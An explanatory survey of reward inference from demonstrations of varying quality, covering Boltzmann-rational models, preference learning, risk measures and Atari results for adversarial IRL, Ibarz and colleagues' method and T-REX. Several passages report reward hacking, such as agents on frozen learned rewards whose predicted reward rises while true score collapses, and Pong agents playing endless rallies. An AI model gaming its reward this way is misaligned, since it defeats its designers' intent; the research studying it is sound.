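# Inferring reward functions from demonstrations of varying quality in Atari and other environments

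## Reward inference, demonstrator skill and measures of risk

Reward inference uses demonstrations of a task to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A demonstration might be a run of a video game or the movements of a robot arm under a human operator's control. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, which a computer can use to train until it can perform the task itself. The approach suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the field and describes its largest published application, a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

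People playing a video game or steering a robot arm for the first time often do badly even though they mean to do well. An algorithm that treats every action as evidence of what the demonstrator wants will interpret mistakes as preferences. The main methods for handling this problem date from 2017 to 2021, and their developers tested many of them on Atari games.

### Breakout as a decision process

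In the Atari game Breakout, a player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen and bounces a ball against a wall of bricks at the top. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the manual for the software researchers use to run these games, lists four actions: do nothing, fire, move right and move left. The player earns points for each brick according to its colour. The player has five lives, and no ball appears until the player presses fire.

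Researchers describe an Atari game as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, 2020) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single Breakout frame does not meet this condition because it does not show which way the ball is moving. Brown therefore feeds the network four successive frames as one state.

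A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a trajectory of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, whose return is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …. With γ at 0.99, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. Most experiments in this literature use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly shifts the policy toward actions that turned out better than expected while keeping each shift small.

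### Copying the player or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use demonstrations. It trains a network by supervised learning to predict the player's action in each recorded state, without using a reward. The training data includes the player's mistakes, and nothing marks them as errors. If a player reaches one ball in three too late, a perfect clone does the same. Real clones tend to do worse, because a small error takes them into states the player never visited, where they have no examples to follow and make further errors. A clone that always takes the player's most common action in each state can avoid random mistakes, but not habitual ones.

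Brown ran the comparison on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations of low and uneven quality for each. The clone scored below the average demonstration on all eight. On Breakout it averaged 13 points, while the demonstrations averaged 14.5 and the best scored 32. On Q*bert it scored 150, compared with a demonstration average of 627, and on Seaquest it scored 0, compared with 373. The test put cloning at a slight disadvantage, because Brown used a variant that receives only the screen images and has to reconstruct the actions.

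Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. A learner can then train on that reward. The reward function also covers states that the demonstrator never reached, and a learner with faster reflexes could in principle use it to outperform the demonstrator.

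Early inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods seldom outperformed the demonstrator. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this is because the methods usually search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look near-optimal. If a Breakout player stays near the left wall out of habit, such a method will tend to infer a reward for staying there.

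A well-known IRL method ties the learner's performance closely to the demonstrator's. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). In Breakout, the features might record bricks destroyed and lives lost. The expected return of a policy is then w·Φ(π), where Φ(π), the policy's feature counts, holds the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with equal feature counts earn equal returns whatever the weights are, so a learner can match the demonstrator's performance by matching its feature counts, without finding out w. This guarantee is useful when the demonstrator is an expert, but if the demonstrator is a novice who averages fourteen bricks, the learner is only guaranteed to average fourteen as well.

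Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, alternates between training a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's states and actions from the policy's and training the policy to make the classifier fail. At convergence, the policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as often as the demonstrator. In Brown's eight games, GAIL beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders, by 370 points to 333.

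### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a flawless demonstrator's behaviour does not identify a unique reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, including one that never presses fire to start play in Breakout.

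Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a constant reward has no preferences and may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent rewarded for bricks. Watching the agent for longer does not help to tell the two apart. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to identify the reward only when the true reward is not constant, and allow any output when it is.

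Different nontrivial rewards can also explain the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds γh(next state) − h(present state) to the reward at each step, where h is any function on states. Over a long trajectory the discounted additions cancel in pairs and sum to −h(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Rawat and Rust add another case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability with which the demonstrator took it. In the probabilistic choice model they study, this reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond it.

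Much of this is harmless if the learner will play the same game under the same rules. The danger, according to Rawat and Rust, is that two rewards that agree on the observed game can lead to different play once the transition function changes, as it would if the ball moved faster.

IRL methods deal with the surplus of compatible rewards in several ways. Ng and Russell choose the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Bayesian methods keep every candidate reward and assign each a probability. Researchers can also collect a different kind of evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) works out what ambiguity remains under several kinds, including preferences between trajectories. A single strict preference rules out the all-zero reward, which gives any two trajectories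 the same return.

### What the assumed skill does to the inference

To learn from an imperfect player, a method needs some account of how imperfect play arises. The usual one is the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, stands for skill. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones at any positive β.

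In a simple example, there is one state and two actions, A and B, whose values differ by 1. A learner that does not know which action is better watches ten choices, seven of A and three of B. If A is better, each choice of A has probability e^β/(1 + e^β) and each choice of B has probability 1/(1 + e^β), so the ten choices together have probability e^(7β)/(1 + e^β)^10. If B is better, they have probability e^(3β)/(1 + e^β)^10. The observed choices are therefore e^(4β) times as probable if A is better as they are if B is better.

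| Assumed β | Chance of the better action | Factor in favour of A | Probability that A is better, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 55 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | about 163,000 | above 0.9999 |

The ten choices are the same in every row, and changing only the assumed skill takes the learner from knowing nothing to near certainty. The skill assumed in the last row is doubtful. A demonstrator with β = 3 would choose B about once in twenty tries, not three times in ten, and the full record is roughly 29 times less probable at β = 3 than at β = 1. The factor in favour of A still grows, so overrating a demonstrator makes the learner overconfident even when the data fit the assumed skill poorly.

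Pooling players of different skill can distort the inference even more. Suppose an expert with β = 1 made the seven choices of A and a novice with β = 0.1 made the three choices of B. The factor is then exp(7 − 0.3), or about 810 to 1 for A. If instead the novice chose A seven times and the expert chose B three times, the factor is exp(0.7 − 3), or about 10 to 1 for B. A learner cannot distinguish these cases if the data doesn't record who made each choice.

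The learner can only partly estimate β from the choices themselves, because the formula contains β and the value gap only as a product. The seven-to-three split puts that product at about 0.85, the logarithm of 7/3, so a gap of 0.85 with β = 1 fits as well as a gap of 8.5 with β = 0.1. If β could be negative, the choices would also fit a player who prefers bad actions, since "B is better, β = −1" gives the same probabilities as "A is better, β = 1". The model rules out such players by assumption. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite 2018 impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann, which show that a learner that prefers simple explanations always faces degenerate solutions when it infers the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of behaviour.

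No one thinks that people really are Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate argue that every behavioural model simple enough to use is wrong about humans, who do not discount the future exponentially and are often sensitive to risk. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model produced large errors in the inferred reward, and a less wrong one produced smaller errors. Brown defends the Boltzmann formula because it has predicted human actions well in several studies, and because learning a demonstrator's biases from data requires a great many tasks with known rewards and can still work no better.

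Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, derived the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the best action but that the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. On this view, the three choices of B were occasions when B really was better, for reasons outside the data. Calling β "skill" assumes instead that those choices were mistakes, which seems right for a novice at Breakout.

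### Comparing whole trajectories

The Boltzmann formula has a practical cost. It uses Q*, so a learner has to solve the game, at least approximately, for each candidate reward it wants to test. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, avoids this by modelling judgments in place of actions. Someone looks at two trajectories and says which is better, and the model gives the probability of preferring trajectory i to trajectory j as

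exp(J_i) / (exp(J_i) + exp(J_j)),

where J_i and J_j are the two returns. Returns of 3 and 2 give a preference probability of 0.73 for the better trajectory. Returns of 103 and 102 give 0.73 as well, since only the difference counts.

Brown and colleagues use this formula as a training objective. A network assigns a reward to every state, the program sums the rewards along each trajectory, and training raises the probability of the preferences that people or labels supplied. For the pair above, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the label favours the trajectory with the higher return, and 1.31 if it favours the other. An all-zero reward gives every comparison a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69, so training can lower the loss by moving away from it.

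An inverse temperature β can also be used here. It multiplies both returns and represents the reliability of the label. At β = 0.1, the preference probability falls from 0.73 to 0.52. The model no longer needs an assumption about how well the demonstrator plays, so both trajectories may be poor as long as someone can say which is worse.

### Two sources of risk and two ways to measure it

A policy trained on an inferred reward can perform badly because the reward is wrong. This is epistemic risk, and better evidence about the demonstrator's goal reduces it. Aleatoric risk is the risk that a policy performs badly even with the right reward, through chance in the game or in its own choice of actions. In the current default version of Breakout, for example, the software has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous action instead of the one the player has just chosen. The same policy therefore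 scores differently from one game to the next, however many demonstrations were used to infer the reward.

Brown uses the same measures, borrowed from finance, for both. Suppose five candidate reward functions are equally probable given the demonstrations, and a policy has expected returns of −10, 2, 4, 6 and 8 under them. Its mean return is 2.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α. At α = 0.8, VaR is 2 because four of the five cases have returns of 2 or more. In some papers, this level would be written as 0.2. VaR doesn't reflect how bad the returns below it are, so it would still be 2 if the −10 were −1,000.

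Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst 1 − α share of cases. The worst fifth here is a single case, so CVaR at 0.8 is −10. The textbook formula, the mean of all returns no greater than VaR, would give −4, because it also counts the case that sits exactly on the boundary. It holds for continuous distributions only. For a finite list of candidate rewards Brown uses a definition that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

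CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) ).

At σ = 2, the average shortfall is 12/5 = 2.4. Dividing by 0.2 gives 12, and 2 − 12 = −10, as it should be.

A cautious policy, by contrast, returns exactly 1 under all five rewards. The first policy has the higher mean and VaR (2 versus 1 for both), but the cautious policy has the higher CVaR (1 versus −10). Which measure is right depends on what a return of −10 would mean in practice. CVaR also has a computational advantage, because finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, whereas optimising CVaR is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

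If the five numbers were scores from five games under one known reward, the arithmetic would be the same, but the risk would be aleatoric. A reported CVaR is therefore of little use to the reader unless the paper states what varies between the numbers.

### Atari as a test bed

Atari games suit this research because each has a true reward, the score, which experimenters can withhold from the learner. The learner sees the screen and the demonstrations, infers a reward, and trains a policy on the inferred reward alone. The experimenters then run the policy and measure its true score. Because the score appears on the screen, where a network could learn to read it, Brown blanks out the score and the number of lives before training. In some experiments the score is not fully withheld, because the experimenters use it to rank the demonstrations.

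One of the two main sources of mixed-quality demonstrations is a PPO agent trained on the true score, with copies saved during training. Early copies play badly, and later ones play better. For most games, Brown saved a copy every 50 training updates and recorded twelve full games. PPO became good at Seaquest so quickly that Brown had to save a copy every five updates. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent had not scored at all by update 3,000, so Brown started saving copies after that. Brown and colleagues made demonstrations for simulated walking robots in the same way.

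Human players are the other source of demonstrations. Brown took twelve novice demonstrations with different scores for each of five games from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, which contains recordings of human play. The Space Invaders demonstrations averaged 290 points, with a best of 470.

Partly trained agents are popular because they are easy to produce at any level of skill. It is less clear how well they represent people. A half-trained network fails differently from a person, and Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differ observably from data synthesised under the standard assumptions about behaviour. The games are also deterministic unless the software adds randomness, and the Farama Foundation warns that an agent can reach top scores by memorising one good sequence of actions. Breakout's current default settings include repeated actions, which make this harder. Scores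 are also not comparable across games (a heavy defeat at Pong is −21, while a middling game of Hero runs to several thousand), so the natural comparison within each game is with the average demonstration and then the best one.

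## Early reward learning on Atari in 2018

By 2018, reinforcement learning agents trained on the game score could outscore humans on about 70 per cent of Atari games, but no inverse reinforcement learning method had reached human level on any of them. Two studies that autumn tried to close this gap. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (Tucker, Gleave and Russell, 2018) used demonstrations alone. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined demonstrations with human judgments about short clips of play, collected during training.

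### A classifier that doubles as a reward

Tucker and colleagues started from adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had developed. Like GAIL, it pits a classifier against a policy, but it builds the classifier around a reward function f. Given a state s and an action a, the classifier estimates the probability that they came from the expert and not from the learner:

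D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

The program already has π(a | s), the learner's probability of taking the action, so only f has to be trained. Suppose the learner moves left with probability 0.2 in some Breakout state. If f is log 0.2, or about −1.6, then D is 0.5, meaning the classifier rates the move as equally likely to have come from the expert or the learner. If the expert moves left more often than the learner, training raises f, and at f = 0, D is 0.83. The learner then trains on f as its reward and moves left more often, so the classifier has to be adjusted again.

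In theory the process stops, as GAIL does, when the learner and the expert behave identically. At that point f(s, a) is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, which is the uninformative reward that Rawat and Rust describe. A learner trained on a novice's demonstrations would therefore play like a novice. Tucker and colleagues did not run into this problem, because their expert was a PPO agent trained on the true score.

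### Why pixels broke the method

Adversarial IRL had succeeded on simulated robots, whose state is a short list of positions and velocities. The state of a difficult simulated humanoid has 376 numbers, while four preprocessed Atari frames have 28,224. With so many inputs and only eight expert trajectories, a classifier can memorise the expert's frames instead of learning what expert play looks like. Its output then gives the learner almost no guidance.

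Tucker and colleagues measured the classifier's memorisation directly by showing it new trajectories from the same expert and counting how often it attributed them to the learner. The rate should be 50 per cent when the expert and learner are indistinguishable, and a higher rate means the classifier recognises only the particular frames it trained on. The original algorithm made the memorisation worse by comparing the expert with only the learner's latest 1,024 steps.

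Small differences in behaviour also matter more in games than in robot tasks. A shot that misses by one pixel earns nothing. An expert may dodge an obstacle by veering left or right, and a reward network that blends the two can favour a slight swerve that hits the obstacle. Adversarial IRL with networks that take images as input, and no other changes, never beat random play on Atari.

Tucker and colleagues made three changes. They trained the classifier on several of the learner's recent runs. They rescaled the reward to a fixed mean and spread, because PPO is designed for a stable reward and this one changed with every classifier update. They also gave the reward network an embedding, a compressed description of each frame, instead of the pixels. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short vector and then rebuilds it, learned the embedding from random play. Ordinary autoencoders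 tended to leave out the ball, so Tucker and colleagues designed one that kept it sharp by assigning each pixel to one of a few classes, each with its own typical shade of grey. The policy still received the raw screen images.

They tested the modified method on Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, and on the Atari racing game Enduro. On Catcher, the best versions came close to the expert, though results varied widely between runs. Most of the gain came from the classifier's larger training set, and the embedding added nothing. On Enduro, the unmodified method scored zero, the same as random play. With more classifier data, the agent scored some points, with or without the embedding. It learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept hitting other cars, and it scored far below the expert's 400-plus points.

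The embedding reduced memorising on Enduro. With 1,024 frames, the embedded classifier misjudged new expert play less often than the pixel classifier did with about sixteen times as many frames. Yet the amount of data affected the agent's score more than the embedding did. The claim in the paper's closing discussion that the embedding substantially improved performance is hard to reconcile with the Catcher results.

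Adversarial methods have improved since then, mostly on easier versions of the problem. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write and refine formulas for turning the classifier's output into a reward. The selected formula outperformed both GAIL and adversarial IRL on simulated robots and miniature versions of Atari games, with ten successful expert demonstrations per task. However, in *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a ball game, GAIL played poorly even though it trained smoothly. Its classifier had correctly learned that experts stay close to the ball, but that is far from enough to define a reward for winning.

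### Judging clips instead of playing

Ibarz and colleagues took their second source of evidence from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used no demonstrations. The agent began by acting at random. As it trained, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward network learned from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent trained on the reward it predicted. About 5,500 human comparisons, which took around five hours, produced substantial learning on most of the seven Atari games tested. On Q*bert, though, the agent never got past the first level with human labels.

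Ibarz and colleagues identify two weaknesses in learning rewards only from a person's choices between clips. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing, and the person choosing conveys only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Demonstrations can help with both, since they show the agent parts of the game that it would not find alone.

### From demonstrations to a policy and a reward

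To start the policy from demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues used deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), an algorithm from Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. The network estimates Q(s, a), the value of each action in each state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Demonstrations cover few states and only one action in each, so ordinary Q-learning on them can leave untried actions with absurdly high values. DQfD prevents this with a large-margin loss on every demonstrated state:

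J_E = max over a of ( Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a) ) − Q(s, a_E).

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin l is 0 for that action and positive for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues set the positive margin to 1. Suppose the demonstrator moved left, and the network assigns a value of 2 to left and 2.5 to right. Adding the margin raises the value for right to 3.5, so the loss is 1.5. The loss reaches zero only when the value for left is at least 1 higher than the value for every other action, and an agent that picks the action with the highest value will then copy the demonstrator.

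The full procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations. The reward network knows nothing yet, so the agent learns mainly from the large-margin loss.
2. The policy plays the game, and an annotator compares 500 pairs of clips from its play. Each clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. In some runs, the program also pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one. This gives 1,000 extra labels without any human work.
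4. The reward network trains on the labels. The policy then trains on the demonstrations again, now with predicted rewards attached.
5. The agent plays 100,000 steps on the predicted reward, the annotator labels new clips, and the reward network updates. This repeats 500 times, with fewer new labels as training goes on.

The full schedule uses 6,800 labels, and shorter ones use 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133. Ibarz and colleagues assume a rate of 750 labels an hour, so the full schedule takes about nine hours. In most experiments, however, the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score. The agent therefore learned from the score indirectly, through labels on less than 1 per cent of its experience.

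### Scores against imitation and the human player

An expert game tester provided the demonstrations, playing three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The table compares the tester's scores with those of three agents that learned from these demonstrations. The imitation scores come from Hester and colleagues. The learned-reward agent received the full schedule of program-generated labels, plus the automatic labels from step 3. The last column shows the scores of DQfD with access to the true score throughout.

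| Game | Human average | Human best | Imitation alone | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 19,844 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 79 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 803 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 99,320 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 34,900 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 0 | −20.4 | 19 | 11 |
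| Private Eye | 72,415 | 74,456 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 99,450 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 101,120 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward beat imitation in every game. In Private Eye, this depended on the automatic labels, because clip comparisons without them made the agent worse than plain imitation. With only about 1,000 comparisons, agents still beat imitation in seven of the nine games.

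The results are much weaker when compared with the human tester's. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only on Pong and Enduro, where the tester was not very good. Brown and colleagues also count Breakout, where the agent scored 85 points and the tester 79. In the other six games the agent stayed well below even the tester's average. Brown and colleagues report that these scores used 3,400 labels, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute them to the full schedule.

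Demonstrations helped most in games where exploration is hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained with clip comparisons alone made no progress. In Q*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance.

### Human labels and program-made labels

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to label clips, with one run per game and schedule. On most games, agents trained with human labels performed about the same as those trained with program-made labels. They did better only on Beam Rider, and clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

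This had more to do with what the contractors chose to reward than with careless labelling. In Pong and Breakout they favoured clips in which the paddle hit the ball, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game's score does not penalise, and the agent became passive. The contractors made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of pairs, but when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to the program's labels, performance dropped much only in Montezuma's Revenge.

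These failures have different causes. A labeller may prefer that the character stay alive, in which case the Atari score is the wrong measure of the learned reward. In Breakout, no labeller wanted the agent to drop the ball. The agent did so because labellers judged clips of under two seconds, which show a hit but often not its consequences.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

To test the learned reward separately, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward network from the best run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A good score from the original agent does not show that the learned reward is good, because the two developed together and the annotator kept correcting the reward as the agent changed.

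The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a finished reward should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. Its predicted reward kept rising while its true score collapsed, because it had found behaviour that the network overvalued, a problem known as reward hacking. Timing was one source of loopholes. The learned reward matched the true one less closely over 25 steps than over 1,000, so an agent could exploit rewards that arrived slightly early or late.

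Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all their labels at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen rewards, and concluded that labelling during training prevents it in Atari. When the agent exploits an error in the learned reward, the exploit appears in the next batch of clips and the annotator can mark it down. The final reward may still be unsafe to reuse.

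McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied the frozen-reward failure in simpler environments. When they gave the original agent on a simulated running robot more training between rounds of labelling, with the number of comparisons fixed, it improved, but new agents trained on its frozen reward did worse. They suspect that the comparisons were concentrated on good behaviour, so the reward gave little guidance to an untrained agent. In a small grid world, averaging five reward networks removed the failures. Christiano and colleagues had used such an average on Atari and Ibarz and colleagues had dropped it, but nobody has shown that dropping it caused the Atari failures.

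In later work on language models, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of repeated labelling and retraining with simulated preferences in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Exploitation of the reward tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after the fourth with every design they tried. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use the same principle to correct hand-written rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They learn the correction from preferences between the current agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which took far fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch.

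### The pull toward the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues attribute the low scores of Ibarz and colleagues' agents to the large-margin loss, which contains no reward term. If the demonstrator moved left where right was better, the predicted reward may raise the value of moving right, but the large-margin loss keeps lowering it until it is one point below the value of moving left. One point is a large gap, because the program scales the predicted reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step. The demonstrations also stay in the agent's memory permanently, so the loss continues to have this effect throughout training.

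The results on Enduro support this. The agent scored about 1,600 without demonstrations and 1,200 with them, and its score rose when Ibarz and colleagues phased out the large-margin loss. The same change lowered scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent depends on the demonstrator to find its way.

The loss draws the agent toward the demonstrations, however, without capping its score. It acts only on states in the demonstrations, and DQfD with the true score reached 310 on Breakout from demonstrations that never exceeded 79. The loss also cannot explain the 500 points on Seaquest, where DQfD with the true score reached 12,400 under the same kind of loss. Ibarz and colleagues attribute that failure to their own set-up, which hid the end of each game from the agent and substituted a small penalty, so the agent gained more by continuing to shoot than by surfacing for air.

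The method also cannot represent differences in skill. The tester's 17-point Breakout game gets the same margin as the 79-point one, and the automatic labels mark clips from both as better than anything the early agent does. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes training on demonstrations first and preferences second as the typical way to combine them. This approach works well in practice but has no obvious place for a ranking of the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues built their method on such a ranking, and it needed no labels during training.

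## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations (T-REX)

Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), introduced by Brown and colleagues, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and infers a reward function that explains the order. None of the demonstrations has to be good. From each demonstration, the method needs only the screen images or robot states, not the demonstrator's actions. The ranking is its only information about the demonstrator's skill, and can come from pairwise comparisons, ratings of individual demonstrations, or known scores.

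A ranking doesn't explain why some runs were better than others, even when it is copied from scores. If the network learns what made the better runs better, an agent trained on the learned reward can outperform every demonstrator. The "extrapolation" in T-REX's full name, Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, refers to this.

### From a ranking to a reward

In the first of T-REX's two stages, a neural network learns to assign a reward r(s) to each state s from the recordings alone. The program picks two demonstrations at random, cuts a clip of the same length from each, and adds up the network's rewards over each clip. The Bradley–Terry model turns the two sums into a probability P of preferring the clip from the better demonstration. The loss is −log P, which is the standard cross-entropy loss for a classifier that predicts which clip came from the better demonstration.

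Suppose each clip has 50 frames, and the network gives an average reward of 0.02 per frame in the worse clip and 0.05 in the better one. The sums are 1.0 and 2.5, the predicted probability of the correct order is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. Training then raises the reward of every frame in the better clip and lowers the reward of every frame in the worse one, in proportion to 0.18, the predicted probability of the wrong order. These changes cancel for scenery that appears equally often in both clips. Over thousands of pairs, the network learns to give higher rewards to whatever appears more often in the better runs.

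T-REX uses clips to get more training data. Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that takes images as input, but they contain a huge number of possible clips. Using clips also makes some labels wrong, because a good player can play badly for a few seconds.

When the program picks two clips to compare, the clip from the better demonstration must start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. Suppose a weak Breakout player has cleared ten bricks by step 400, while a strong player at step 20 has cleared none. Comparing these two moments would train the network to give a full wall a higher reward than a broken one. The timing rule excludes such pairs, and it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than choosing clips at random. It probably suits Breakout, where the missing bricks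 are a visible record of progress, better than Pong, where the screen looks much the same after every point.

A ranking, like any strict preference, rules out the all-zero reward. Because the clips are equally long, it also rules out every other constant reward. With whole games of different lengths, a reward of 1 per frame could explain the ranking if the better players lasted longer.

In the second stage, PPO trains a new agent on the learned reward, which is now frozen, without any human labeling. Several of Ibarz and colleagues' frozen rewards had failed in this setup, so it is a hard test of the reward.

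### Twelve demonstrations per game

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took twelve demonstrations from partly trained PPO agents and used the true score only to rank them. They trained the reward network on 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. They blanked out the score and the number of lives, as well as other displays in some games, including the car's race position in Enduro, the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the power level in Hero.

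In Enduro, an agent trained on short clips scored no points, so the network compared whole games instead, using only every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame.

Brown and colleagues then used PPO to train an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames. They did this with three random seeds and reported the best seed's average score over 30 games, so a typical run may score lower than the T-REX results below.

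| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 40 | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
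| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

Cloning from observation used the same twelve demonstrations as T-REX. GAIL received the demonstrator's actions, and because it performed badly with poor demonstrations, Brown and colleagues gave it ten demonstrations from the agent that had produced the best one. Despite these advantages, it scored lower than T-REX on seven games, and both scored zero on Hero.

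T-REX outscored the best demonstration on every game except Hero, and more than doubled its score on four. On Breakout it scored 221 points, while no demonstration had scored more than 32. Brown and colleagues looked for the frames with the highest and lowest predicted reward. In Breakout, the highest-reward frame shows many bricks gone and the ball on its way to another, and the lowest-reward frame shows an intact wall. A reward like this keeps rising long after the point where the best demonstration ended. In Space Invaders, the highest-reward frame shows every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

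The T-REX experiments also tested extrapolation directly by comparing predicted and true returns on runs much better than any demonstration. The two agreed closely on Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but not on Hero, Pong or Q*bert.

### Hero, Pong and Q*bert

In Hero, the player moves through a maze, blows up walls, rescues people and fights enemies. T-REX scored 0, although even cloning scored 2,167. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game.

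The Pong agent scored −2, which was better than the best demonstration but still a loss. Its learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. This mistake is understandable because the demonstrators lost all twelve games, and among heavy defeats, a longer game usually means a better player. The network had no examples of quick wins. The sigmoid function used to keep the rewards on a manageable scale may have added to the problem. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so every additional frame earned a positive reward, whatever was on the screen.

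T-REX's score on Q*bert is the highest in the table relative to the demonstrations, but it is the weakest evidence that T-REX inferred the right reward. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, chased by a snake called Coily. PPO found a repeatable way to make Coily jump off the edge, which earns points each time. None of the demonstrations contained this trick, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. The agent reached 32,346 points because optimising that reward happened to lead it to the trick.

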